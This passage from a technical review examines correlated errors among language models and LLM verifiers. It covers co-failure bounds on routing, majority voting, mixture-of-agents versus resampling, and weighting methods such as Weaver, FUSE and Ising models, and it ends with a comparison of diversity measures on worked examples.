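so an r of 0.78 appears as a ρ of 0.57. On MATH-500, the average r was 0.78 and the average ρ 0.53. With the correct value, the copula predicts that all 67 models fail on 2.1% of problems. The observed 5.2% is about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. With 0.53 in its place, the prediction drops to 0.16%, and the observed rate looks 32 times too high. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

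Averaging over pairs does not explain the remaining factor of 2.5, because the prediction rose only to 2.3% when Chen gave every pair its own correlation. In programming, the observed rate was 3.1 times (1.5 to 6.2) the single-factor prediction.

Chen's explanation is that a few tasks defeat every model, whatever happens on the rest. If such tasks make up a share π, and on all others each model errs independently with probability α, then

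β = π + (1 − π) α^m.

If all models fail the same 5% of tasks (π) and each independently fails 30% of the rest (α), the share of tasks they all fail (β) is 13.6% for two models and 5.2% for five, and it never falls below 5%. The copula's prediction keeps falling towards zero as models are added, so the gap between it and β widens. In Chen's data, the ratio of observed to predicted failures rose from 1.0 for pairs, which the copula matches by design, to 2.5 for the full pool.

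Wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern as tasks that are too hard for every model. If six of the 17 shared failures on MATH-500 came from wrong keys, β would be 3.3%, or 1.6 times the prediction. Whatever the exact ratio, the even and odd pools are enough to show that β can't be inferred from pairwise correlation. The size of the resulting error in practice remains uncertain.

### Checking the room for improvement

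Chen turns the bound into a test that a team can run before it builds a router. The team runs each model on n tasks with known answers and counts the K tasks that every model misses. It calculates a lower confidence limit for β, which is the smallest β at which K or more shared failures would not be surprising. It then subtracts this limit and the best model's accuracy from 1 to get a cautious upper limit on the gain. On MATH-500, 17 shared failures in 330 tasks give a lower limit of 3.0%, so no selection method should beat the best model by more than 13.4 points. If the extra runs cost more than such a gain is worth, the team can skip building the router.

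Chen calls this a "$0 certificate", but it is free only for a team that already has graded results from every model. The test is also uninformative when K is zero, because the lower limit is then zero too. The team learns only that it can't remove more errors than the best model makes.

The calculation treats the best model's accuracy as exact. A more direct estimate from the same data counts the tasks that the best model gets wrong and at least one other model gets right. MATH-500 had 37 such tasks, or 11.2% of the total, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 15%.

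#### Routers that gained almost nothing

A router may be unable to close even a large gap between the best model and the ceiling. Chen tested four routers with a pool of 15 models on a mix of mostly easy questions, where the best model scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. The first router predicted the right model from a question's words and subject, and captured 9% of the available gain, with an interval from −67% to 50%. The second used a stronger method to predict each model's success, but did slightly worse than always using the best model. The third predicted the best model for each question directly, and lost more accuracy than a perfect router would have gained. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, received each question with a short description of every model's strengths. It gained nothing because it chose the best overall model every time.

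Chen attributes this to questions containing little information about which strong model will get them right. Luck may be part of the reason. If ten models each have an independent, even chance on a task, at least one is right 99.9% of the time, but no router can be right more than half the time. The ceiling counts such lucky answers as available gain. We can't separate them from real differences in skill with one attempt per model, though we might with repeated attempts. Chen had not stored the questions for the larger pools, so nobody has yet tested a router on those pools, including the multiple-choice science set, where the apparent gain is 15 points.

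A cascade can still save money without raising the ceiling on accuracy. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers differed too much. On held-out questions, this was 11.4 points more accurate than passing on the same number of questions at random. Agreement among the five answers was useful here for deciding which questions to pass on because most of the questions were easy.

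### A 98.4% ceiling and an 84.3% vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the highest score a vote could have reached. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3%. That was about ten points better than the average model but worse than each of the top four, the best of which, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

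When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer the questions, but that no unsupervised rule for combining their answers can recover it. The ceiling is weak evidence for the first claim, because fifteen independent guessers would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions, slightly more than the real models did. The second claim goes beyond the experiment, which compared the best model only with a plain majority vote.

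β is just as hard to interpret here. All 15 models missed five questions, and Manrique and colleagues found a likely cause for each. One depended on a document that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous, and one turned on a contested doctrine. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", which the models tended to avoid.

The vote loses to the best model partly because weak models outnumber it. Suppose a model with accuracy p gets two partners, each with accuracy q, and all errors are independent. The partners change the result only when they agree with each other against the first model. They correct it with probability (1 − p)q² and, if their wrong answers coincide, spoil it with probability p(1 − q)². Voting therefore helps only when

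[q/(1 − q)]² > p/(1 − p).

For a model that is right 90.5% of the time, the partners need to be right more than 75.5% of the time. Nine of the other 14 models did not exceed that threshold on the law questions. Chen found the same problem in most of the 455 possible groups of three from the 15-model pool. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the best member on MMLU-Pro and two points less on the easier mix.

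Kohli's nine judges also had a low co-failure rate, with all nine wrong on only 5.1% of the MNLI items, but their vote was wrong on 28%.

### Mixing models or resampling the best one

If weak partners do so much harm, a team might do better to use all its runs on its best model. Researchers have debated this mainly for mixture-of-agents, in which several models propose answers and another model, the aggregator, combines them into a new one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind self-consistency, introduced the method in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

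Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, replaced the mixture's different models with six samples from the strongest one, a method they called Self-MoA. The table shows their main comparisons, each of which used the same aggregator for the mixture and for Self-MoA.

| Test | Best model, one answer | Best mixture | Best model, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, six general models | 53.1% | 59.1% | 65.7% |
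| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |
| Average of the last three, one choice for all | 54.7% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| MMLU, two models of similar accuracy | 66.4% | 70.7% | 71.3% |

The AlpacaEval mixture included much weaker models, with individual scores as low as 25.4%. For the next three rows, Li and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model. Resampling the right specialist beat all 13 on every task, but that requires knowing the type of task in advance. When a single choice had to be used for all three tasks, two of the mixtures beat resampling the best single model, by 0.2 and 0.4 points.

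Resampling was not always worth the extra compute either. On MATH, a single answer from the mathematics model beat both methods, because the general model used as the aggregator was weaker at mathematics. When the mathematics model aggregated its own answers, it scored 69.8%, only 0.2 points above a single answer.

Li and colleagues found that both the proposers' average accuracy and the variety of their outputs improved the final score. Across about 70 mixtures per task, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy raised the score by 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same increase in variety raised it by 1.4 to 2.8. However, their measure of variety compares the text of the answers, so two models that fail on the same tasks in different words count as diverse.

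The comparison closest to a fair test of mixing used two similar models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, which scored 66.4% and 66.2% on MMLU with single answers. Six samples from Llama scored 71.3%, six from Qwen 69.0%, and three from each 70.7%. Mixing did worse than resampling Llama but better than the average of resampling either model. A team could hardly have known to choose Llama from a 0.2-point difference in single-answer scores.

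Chen's result favours mixing models over resampling the best one. Chen took six models from the 15-model pool, all with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, and compared three answers from different models with three samples from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples and 0.42 between different models, so three repeated samples were worth about 1.2 independent votes and three answers from different models about 1.6. The mixed answers were 2.7 points more accurate on average. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 different splits of the samples, and mixing was more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Chen describes the benefit as supported in one setting, not established.

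The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both find that diversity helps when the models are about equally good, but that a weak model lowers performance by more than its diversity raises it. In Li and colleagues' data, adding Llama to 30 samples from Qwen raised accuracy by around 2 points, while adding a model that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, firms that each used a different company's latest model made better hires than firms that picked models at random, even though the latest models made more correlated errors.

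## Weighting verifiers whose errors are linked

A plain vote counts weak and strong verifiers equally, and it treats two verifiers that tend to make the same mistakes as if they were independent. Weighting the votes could correct both problems, but a team has to know how accurate each verifier is and which verifiers fail together. Most teams have few labelled results to learn this from.

### One verifier added to a vote of seven

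*When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (Shu, 2026) studies a simple case in which seven samples from one model vote on a problem, and a vote from a second model, the verifier, then replaces one of them. Each vote records only whether an answer was right. Replacing one vote changes the number of right votes by at most one, so it can change the majority only if three or four of the seven votes were right. On all other panels the gain is zero, however good the verifier is and however correlated the votes are.

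Call a panel with three or four right votes contested. With three right votes, the majority is wrong. The verifier rescues the panel if it is right and takes the place of a wrong vote, which is the case for four of the seven possible replacements. With four right votes, the majority is right, and the verifier spoils the result if it is wrong and takes the place of one of the four right votes. Averaged over all seven replacements, this gives

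gain on contested panels = 4/7 × [q₃a₃ − q₄(1 − a₄)],

where q₃ and q₄ are the shares of contested panels with three and four right votes, and a₃ and a₄ are the verifier's accuracies on them.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini supplied the panels and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the verifier. Shu ran three panels on each of 190 hard problems from MATH-500, and 59 of the 570 panels were contested. Three votes were right on 33 of the contested panels, and the verifier was right on 31 of those. Four votes were right on the other 26, and the verifier was right on 20 and wrong on six. The gain is therefore 4/7 × (31 − 6)/59, or 24.2 percentage points.

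Shu then swapped the two models' roles and drew two new panels per problem. Of the 51 contested panels, 13 had three right votes and 38 had four. GPT-4o mini, now the verifier, was right on six of the 13 and wrong on 16 of the 38. The result is 4/7 × (6 − 16)/51, a loss of 11.2 points.

### Accuracy on the contested tasks

Both experiments used a verifier from a different developer than the panel's model, so a different origin is not enough to make a verifier useful. A little algebra shows what is. The verifier's accuracy on contested panels is A = q₃a₃ + q₄a₄, and the vote's own accuracy on them is q₄, so the formula becomes

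gain on contested panels = 4/7 × (A − q₄).

A verifier helps if, on panels where the vote is nearly tied, it is right more often than the vote. The table applies this test to Shu's four experiments, two on mathematics and two on programming. Its last column averages the gain over all panels, including those where one vote can't change the result.

| Panel and verifier | Verifier, all panels | Verifier, contested | Vote, contested | Gain, contested | Gain, all panels |
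|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (maths) | 86.1% | 86.4% | 44.1% | +24.2 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4o mini (maths) | 63.2% | 54.9% | 74.5% | −11.2 | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, GPT-4.1 mini (code) | 87.0% | 35.7% | 78.6% | −24.5 | −1.4 |
| Doubao 1.5 Lite, GPT-5.4 (code) | 98.8% | 97.2% | 66.7% | +17.5 | +2.6 |

GPT-4.1 mini's overall accuracy of 87% nearly matched that of the samples it joined, but its accuracy fell to 36% on the contested panels, where it overturned right decisions and corrected no wrong ones. Neither overall accuracy nor error correlation would have been a reliable warning. The correlation between the verifier's errors and those of individual panel votes was 0.07 in both the first mathematics experiment, which had the largest gain, and the second, which had a loss.

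Shu also tested a weakened DeepSeek, changing randomly chosen correct verdicts to wrong ones until its overall accuracy matched that of GPT-4o mini. The weakened DeepSeek still added 11.5 points on contested panels, because it was about 64% accurate there, compared with 44% for the vote.

These experiments have serious limits. Marking votes as right or wrong requires the answer key, so the scheme would not work on new requests. The loss of 24.5 points comes from only 14 contested panels on nine problems, and just three of those had three right votes. Shu also chose the later experiments after seeing the first result, and the study is a single-author preprint.

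The harm also almost disappears under an ordinary plurality vote. In a reanalysis of the mathematics experiments, the verifier contributed its own answer instead of a verdict, and ties counted as wrong. On the panels that one vote could change, DeepSeek still raised accuracy by 15.0 points, while GPT-4o mini lowered it by only 0.9 points, which is not statistically significant. A weak verifier's wrong answer is often one that no other panel member gave, so it seldom overtakes the leading answer, whereas a wrong verdict counts directly against the correct side.

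Even the successful case is a poor use of a strong model. A majority vote of seven GPT-4o mini samples was correct on about 64% of the problems. Giving DeepSeek one of the seven votes added 2.5 points, while using its answer alone would have added about 22. However, DeepSeek is a reasoning model and writes longer answers.

### Negative weights

A verifier that gives scores allows finer weighting than one that casts a single vote. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, combined self-consistency with process reward models, which are verifiers trained to score the steps of a solution. Each sampled solution votes for its answer with a weight that depends on its score:

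weight = ln[P(score | right) / P(score | wrong)] + ln[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)],

where q is the chance that a sample is right and m is the number of different answers. The formula assumes that samples and scores are independent once the right answer is fixed.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question with five possible answers. The second term is then 0.98. A low score that is five times as common among wrong solutions as among right ones contributes −1.61, which gives a weight of −0.63. A high score that is four times as common among right solutions as among wrong ones gives a weight of 2.37. An answer shared by three low-scored solutions therefore totals −1.89 and loses to an answer with a single high-scored solution, although it would win a plain vote three to one.

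Kuang and colleagues tested simplified versions of this rule with five models and seven scorers. They used questions with known answers to choose the score at which weights turn negative. With 32 samples per problem on MATH, one version beat weighting by the raw score by 0.2 to 3.2 points, depending on the scorer. It was more accurate than raw-score weighting while using about 37% of the computation on MATH and 21% on MATH-500.

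The negative weights fall on low-scored solutions, not on the scorer as a whole, because a low score is evidence against an answer. The formula produces these weights even when the scorer shares no errors with the model it scores. Shu, however, describes the result as a negative weight on the scorer itself and suggests that the two might share errors.

A verifier as a whole can deserve a negative weight too, for the reason Shu has in mind. Suppose two judges grade the same work. The standard deviation of the errors is 1 point for judge A and 2 points for judge B, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The weights that minimize the variance of the combined error are 1.33 for A and −0.33 for B, because B's larger errors indicate which way A has probably erred. The variance falls from 1 for A alone to 0.8.

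Weights based on a wrong estimate of the correlation can make the result worse. If the true correlation is 0.4, the same weights raise the variance to 1.51, and the team would have done better to use A alone. With nine judges, there are 36 such correlations to estimate. Errors in these estimates may explain why correlation-based weights helped Kohli's panel on one dataset and made it worse on another.

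### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With dozens of verifiers, even estimating each one's accuracy takes many labels. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used 33 open models to assess answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the models were trained as scorers and others were prompted as judges. When the weights were set using all the correct labels, the weighted score beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy dropped by about 20% on average.

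Their method, Weaver, mostly replaces labels with agreement between verifiers. It has four steps:

1. Turn every verifier's scores into pass or fail, and drop verifiers that appear uninformative.
2. Label about 1% of the questions, or five to ten of them, to estimate what share of the responses is right.
3. Find the accuracies that best reproduce how often each verifier passes a response and how often each pair passes the same one.
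4. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability that each response is right, and return the most probable one.

Three verifiers are enough to show how agreement reveals accuracy. Assume that each is equally accurate on right and wrong responses and that their errors are independent. Two verifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree at the rate a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Let c₁₂ be twice this rate minus 1. Then

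c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), and so (2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

If the first and second verifiers agree on 74% of responses, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%, the values of c are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Without using any labels, we can calculate from these values that the first verifier's accuracy is 90%, the second's is 80% and the third's is 60%.

Linked errors make this calculation inaccurate. Suppose the accuracies are unchanged, but the second and third verifiers share some mistakes and agree on 65% of responses instead of 56%. The formula attributes the extra agreement to accuracy and estimates the three accuracies at 75%, 97% and 66%. With the true accuracies, a weighted vote would always follow the first verifier, because its weight, ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, exceeds the other two combined. With the distorted estimates, it always follows the second. If half of the responses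 are right, the vote's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues make the independence assumption in the third and fourth steps, but the method still performed well. Llama gave 100 answers to each question from four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. A single answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, a majority vote 72.2%, and Weaver's choice 87.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 86.7% with one answer.

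That accuracy takes a lot of computation, because running 33 verifiers on 100 answers means 3,300 checks per question. To reduce this, the group trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score directly. The model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science benchmark. Computation per question fell 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The paper claims a 99.97% reduction, which would fit if that figure covers only checking the answers and the exaFLOP totals also include generating them.

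The small model was trained on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested on the remaining 20%, so a shop that trained one on refund requests could not assume that it would work on warranty claims. The shop would also still need the full set of verifiers to produce the training data.

### Reducing dependence before weighting

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit the damage from linked errors without labels. It starts from a 2015 method by Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, which estimates verifiers' accuracies from their agreement and then sets weights as if all verifiers were independent. On Weaver's data, the earlier method did worse than a plain average in seven of ten settings.

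FUSE first looks for signs of dependence. The covariance of two verifiers measures how much their verdicts vary together, and a three-way covariance does the same for three. If any three verifiers make independent errors once it is fixed whether a response is right, then for verifiers i, j and k

three-way covariance of i, j and k / covariance of i and j = −2b(2π_k − 1).

Here π_k is the average of verifier k's accuracy on right responses and its accuracy on wrong ones, and b is the share of right responses minus the share of wrong ones. The right-hand side does not depend on i or j, so the ratio should be the same whichever pair i, j is used with k. A large spread between pairs proves that the verifiers are dependent, though a small one does not prove that they are independent. Calculating the spread requires only the verifiers' verdicts.

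FUSE then adjusts each verifier's pass mark to minimize this spread. For example, two judges might both give a fluent but wrong answer 6 out of 10. If both pass marks are 5, both judges wrongly accept the answer, but if one pass mark is 7, that judge rejects it.

Once the pass marks are set, FUSE estimates the verifiers' accuracies with a spectral method, which extends the three-verifier calculation to the covariances between all pairs of verifiers. If the verifiers are independent, each one can be assigned a number so that the covariance between any two is the product of their numbers. The method finds the numbers that best reproduce the covariances and converts them into accuracies.

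In the last step, FUSE calculates the probability that a response is right from each group of three verifiers and averages the results over all groups, which avoids treating all the verifiers as independent at once. It then uses the averages as provisional labels to fit weights to the original scores. FUSE can repeat the whole procedure for each question, so a verifier may count for more on algebra than on geometry.

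Lee and colleagues compared the methods on Weaver's data, with 100 answers per question from each of two Llama models. The table shows averages over their five benchmarks. Weaver and logistic regression (a standard way to fit weights) used labels for 5% of the questions.

| Method | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.4% | 63.1% |
| Majority vote among the answers | 52.3% | 67.6% |
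| Plain average of the verifiers' scores | 60.1% | 77.9% |
| Best single verifier | 63.1% | 74.2% |
| Logistic regression | 60.8% | 82.7% |
| Weaver | 64.3% | 81.8% |
| FUSE | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Most of the improvement over voting came from using verifiers at all. For the 70B model, a plain average of their scores was 10.3 points better than the vote, and FUSE's weights added another 4.0. This also affects how to interpret Weaver's original results, where the main comparison was with an average of ten scorers that had done well on RewardBench. Weaver beat that average by 18.6 points, but the plain average in Lee and colleagues' comparison is a much stronger baseline.

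Lee and colleagues also report lower scores for Weaver on one benchmark, GPQA. The original paper reports 72.1% on GPQA Diamond. Lee and colleagues used two sets of GPQA questions, and Weaver scored 66.4% on the set whose baseline results match the original paper's and 64.1% on the other. Replacing 72.1% with 66.4% would lower Weaver's average over the original four benchmarks to 86.2%, slightly below the 86.7% that o3-mini reached with one answer and no verifiers.

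Weights learned on one kind of task can hurt results on another. When Lee and colleagues mixed 100 questions from each benchmark, Weaver did worse than a plain average in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.8 points. Weaver lost the most when all its labels came from one benchmark. FUSE beat the plain average by 1.0 to 2.4 points.

FUSE was also tested on harder questions, including 649 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Seven verifiers chose among 50 answers from Gemini 3 Pro. A randomly chosen answer was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the plain average's choice, 53.5% for the best verifier's and 54.3% for FUSE's. FUSE's lead over the best verifier was about five questions. On 123 problems adapted from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, FUSE and the plain average both scored 63.8%. The nine verifiers used there were about equally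 good and nearly independent, so weighting them could correct little.

### When agreement is a warning

Weaver and FUSE adjust how much each verifier counts. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, also model what it means when particular judges agree. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to line up. Let v_j be 1 if judge j approves an item and 0 if it rejects it. For items of a given true type, right or wrong, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

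exp(Σ h_j v_j + Σ W_jk v_j v_k),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The number h_j sets how readily judge j approves. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to approve together and negative if one tends to reject what the other approves.

If the couplings between verifiers are the same for right and wrong items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights differ from those for independent verifiers. If the couplings differ between right and wrong items, the best rule also gives a weight to each pair of votes. Two approvals together may then be weaker evidence that an item is right than the sum of the two, or even evidence that it is wrong.

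Suppose ten judges review refund decisions, half of which are wrong. When a decision is right, each judge independently approves it 70% of the time. Among the wrong decisions, 80% have a visible fault, and each judge rejects these 95% of the time. In the other 20%, confident wording hides the fault, and each judge approves them 95% of the time. Each judge is therefore 70% accurate on right decisions and 77% accurate on wrong ones, well above chance.

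Suppose all ten judges approve. If their errors were independent, these accuracies would give odds of 68,000 to 1 that the decision is right (0.70¹⁰ against 0.23¹⁰). But all ten judges approve 2.8% of right decisions and 12.0% of wrong ones, so the decision is wrong with probability 81%. Right decisions usually draw a few objections, while almost all the wrong decisions that get ten approvals have a hidden fault, so unanimous approval is a sign of the shared blind spot.

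Adding judges doesn't help a method that assumes their errors are independent. It keeps accepting wrong decisions with hidden faults, which make up 10% of all decisions. With enough judges, a rule that accounts for the dependence can separate every case, because about 95% of judges approve a hidden fault and only about 70% approve a right decision. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which every judge is better than chance. As the number of judges grows, the best rule's error goes to zero, but the independence rule's error stays above a fixed level.

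The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Unanimous verdicts from Kohli's nine judges were considerably more reliable than split ones. A team would need evidence that its own judges behave like those in the example before treating agreement as a warning.

In the experiments, ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek judged whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. The researchers fitted each method to 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items by alternately estimating the true answers and updating the statistical model. Accuracies are averages over 20 trials.

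| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The better Ising model beat the weighted vote by 7 to 10 points. On the summaries, about half of which were accurate, the plain vote did little better than guessing, probably because the judges gave one of the two verdicts too readily. The weighted vote also corrects for that, so it is a better baseline for measuring the gain from modelling dependence.

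Separate couplings for ten judges require 90 pair values, which is a lot to estimate from 1,000 unlabelled summaries and may be why the simpler model did as well there. The theorem also assumes that the true values are known, and the group has not proved that its fitting procedure finds them.

The fitted couplings show which judges tend to vote together after accounting for the other judges' votes. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus had the strongest coupling of any pair on all three tasks. On the summaries, the average coupling was 0.32 between Anthropic's models and 0.11 between models from different developers. Kohli found a much smaller gap in his panel, but the two results are compatible because he measured total error correlation, which includes errors that judges share because an item is difficult for all of them.

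### Why weighting recovered so little from nine judges

These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's finding that established weighting methods recovered little of the accuracy his panel lost to shared errors. The next table compares the results. For Kohli's panel, the weighted method is Dawid–Skene on AlphaNLI, where it did best. It is FUSE for the four selection tasks and the Ising model with separate couplings for the last three rows.

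| Setting | Verifiers | Plain vote or average | Weighted method | Best single verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| Best of 100 answers, Llama 70B | up to 33 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 74.2% |
| Best of 100 answers, Llama 8B | up to 33 | 60.1% | 64.4% | 63.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, best of 50 | 7 | 51.4% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Olympiad shortlist, best of 50 | 9 | 63.8% | 63.8% | 59.7% |
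| Relevance | 10 | 80.4% | 91.2% | not reported |
| Toxicity | 10 | 69.5% | 79.2% | not reported |
| Summaries | 10 | 56.1% | 80.1% | not reported |

The results conflict partly because the baselines differ. Kohli compared his methods with the best judge and with a simulated panel of independent judges, both of which are hard to beat. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared theirs only with votes. If their best judge scored 92% on relevance, the gain over the vote would be real, but a team with enough labels to find that judge would not need the other nine judges.

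The baseline can't fully explain FUSE's advantage, because FUSE also beat the best single verifier in all four averages in the table. The lead was 7.7 points for Llama 70B but only 1.3 for Llama 8B. These leads may be slightly overstated, because Lee and colleagues defined the best verifier as the one that most accurately separated right answers from wrong ones, and another verifier might have been better at picking the top answer.

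The task probably matters more. Kohli's judges had to give a verdict on every item, whereas Weaver and FUSE only had to rank one right answer first among 50 or 100. Shared errors do less harm in selection. If a question's wording makes every verifier score too high, the scores of all its answers rise together and the ranking stays the same. The same bias would turn a panel's rejections into approvals. Selection can also succeed when verifiers reject some right answers, as long as another one remains.

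Weighting also helps only when verifiers differ in accuracy. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers were up to 37.5 points apart, so a plain average gave some poor verifiers far too much influence. Kohli's judges were about equally accurate on MNLI. The nine verifiers on the Olympiad problems were also about equally accurate, and weighting them gained nothing.

The number of verifiers seems less important than their variety. With only seven verifiers, FUSE scored 2.9 points higher than a plain average on Humanity's Last Exam. In Weaver's experiments, adding verifiers in order of accuracy raised the result by up to 8.5 points over the best single verifier, but the gains shrank as more were added. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to shared biases on hard questions.

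Using scores instead of votes doesn't explain the difference well either. FUSE uses scores, which contain more information, in its final step. But Weaver converted its scores to pass or fail, which worked better than the alternatives tried, and the Ising model used only yes-or-no votes.

The Ising experiments are the closest match to Kohli's, with a similar number of judges and one verdict per item. Kohli claims that no weighting can fix correlated votes, and he extends this claim to methods that model shared causes of error, but he did not test any of those methods. His argument is also about weights on individual votes, while the Ising model with separate couplings uses pairs of votes as evidence too.

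A direct test would take little work, because Li and colleagues have published the votes of 32 judges on Kohli's three datasets. AlphaNLI has only two labels, as the Ising model requires. Fitting the model to those votes and comparing it with the best judge would show whether agreement patterns add information beyond the best judge's votes. For agents, the same comparison would need verdicts on whole trajectories, since all the gains in the table come from short answers, comments and summaries.

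## Choosing a measure of diversity and applying it

A team that wants checkers with different weaknesses needs a way to measure whether it has them. Researchers use at least ten measures of diversity, and a panel that scores better on nearly all of them can still get more votes wrong. The right measure depends on whether the team will combine the results by voting, pass them to a selector, or average them to estimate how good an agent is.

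### What ten measures calculate

Most measures for a pair of components start from four shares of the tasks: both are right (a), only the first is right (b), only the second is right (c), or both are wrong (d). Then

disagreement = b + c,

double fault = d,

Yule's Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

Q has the same sign as φ, the error correlation calculated for Kohli's judges, and both are zero when errors are independent. Otherwise, Q tends to be farther from zero. For example, if a strong model is wrong on 10% of tasks and a weak one is wrong on 30%, including every task the strong model gets wrong, Q is 1, its maximum, while φ is 0.51.

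Cohen's kappa is the share of tasks on which two components agree, minus the share expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. When it is calculated from whether each component was right or wrong on each task, and the two error rates are equal, it equals φ. Researchers also calculate it from the verdicts themselves, as Verga and colleagues did to compare their panel's verdicts with people's.

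φ and the three formulas above do not distinguish one wrong answer from another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a similarity measure for multiple-choice questions, CAPA, that does. It compares how often two models choose the same option with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

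If the models are right with probabilities s₁ and s₂ and each question has m options, the expected agreement is s₁s₂ + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)/(m − 1). The last term assumes independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA can also use the probability a model gives to each option, so a slight preference counts for less than a strong one.

For example, two models each get 70% of four-option questions right, and both are wrong on 20%. Their φ is 0.52, whichever wrong options they pick. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree 52% of the time (0.49 + 0.09/3). If these two always pick the same wrong option when both are wrong, they agree on 80% of questions and CAPA is 0.58. If they always pick different ones, they agree on 60% and CAPA is 0.17. The difference matters for a plurality vote because scattered wrong answers are easier to outvote.

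The last measure in the table, answer entropy, describes how evenly a group's answers are spread. If p(x) is the share of answers equal to x, the entropy is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and 2^H is an effective number of different answers. That number is 1 when all the answers are the same and 2 when they split evenly between two.

| Measure | What it needs | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Two sets of verdicts | How many tasks a person would have to settle |
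| Cohen's kappa | Verdicts, or an outcome matrix | Whether one judge can stand in for another |
| Yule's Q | Outcome matrix | Whether one component's errors include all of another's |
| Double fault | Outcome matrix | Which second check misses the fewest of the first one's errors |
| φ | Outcome matrix | Which components duplicate each other |
| Agreement when both err | Answers and an answer key | Whether wrong answers will pile up in a plurality vote |
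| CAPA | Answers and a key, ideally with probabilities | Which judge is least like the model it will assess |
| n_eff | Outcome matrix for the whole panel | How wide the error bars on an average should be |
| Co-failure rate β | Outcome matrix for the whole panel | Whether a selector or router has room to help |
| Answer entropy | Answers only | Whether more samples still bring new answers |

### Two panels of three checkers

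The next table compares two panels of three checkers on the same ten tasks. Every checker is wrong on three tasks. The pairwise measures are averages over the three pairs of checkers in each panel.

| | Panel one | Panel two |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the first checker | tasks 1, 2, 3 | tasks 1, 2, 3 |
| Errors of the second checker | tasks 1, 2, 4 | tasks 1, 4, 5 |
| Errors of the third checker | tasks 1, 5, 6 | tasks 2, 4, 6 |
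| Disagreement | 33% | 40% |
| Double fault | 13.3% | 10% |
| Yule's Q | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| φ and Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| n_eff | 2.12 | 2.74 |
| Co-failure rate β | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a perfect selector | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 80% | 70% |

Panel two looks more diverse on every measure, and its checkers never all fail on the same task. But its vote is only as accurate as a single checker, while panel one's vote is ten points more accurate.

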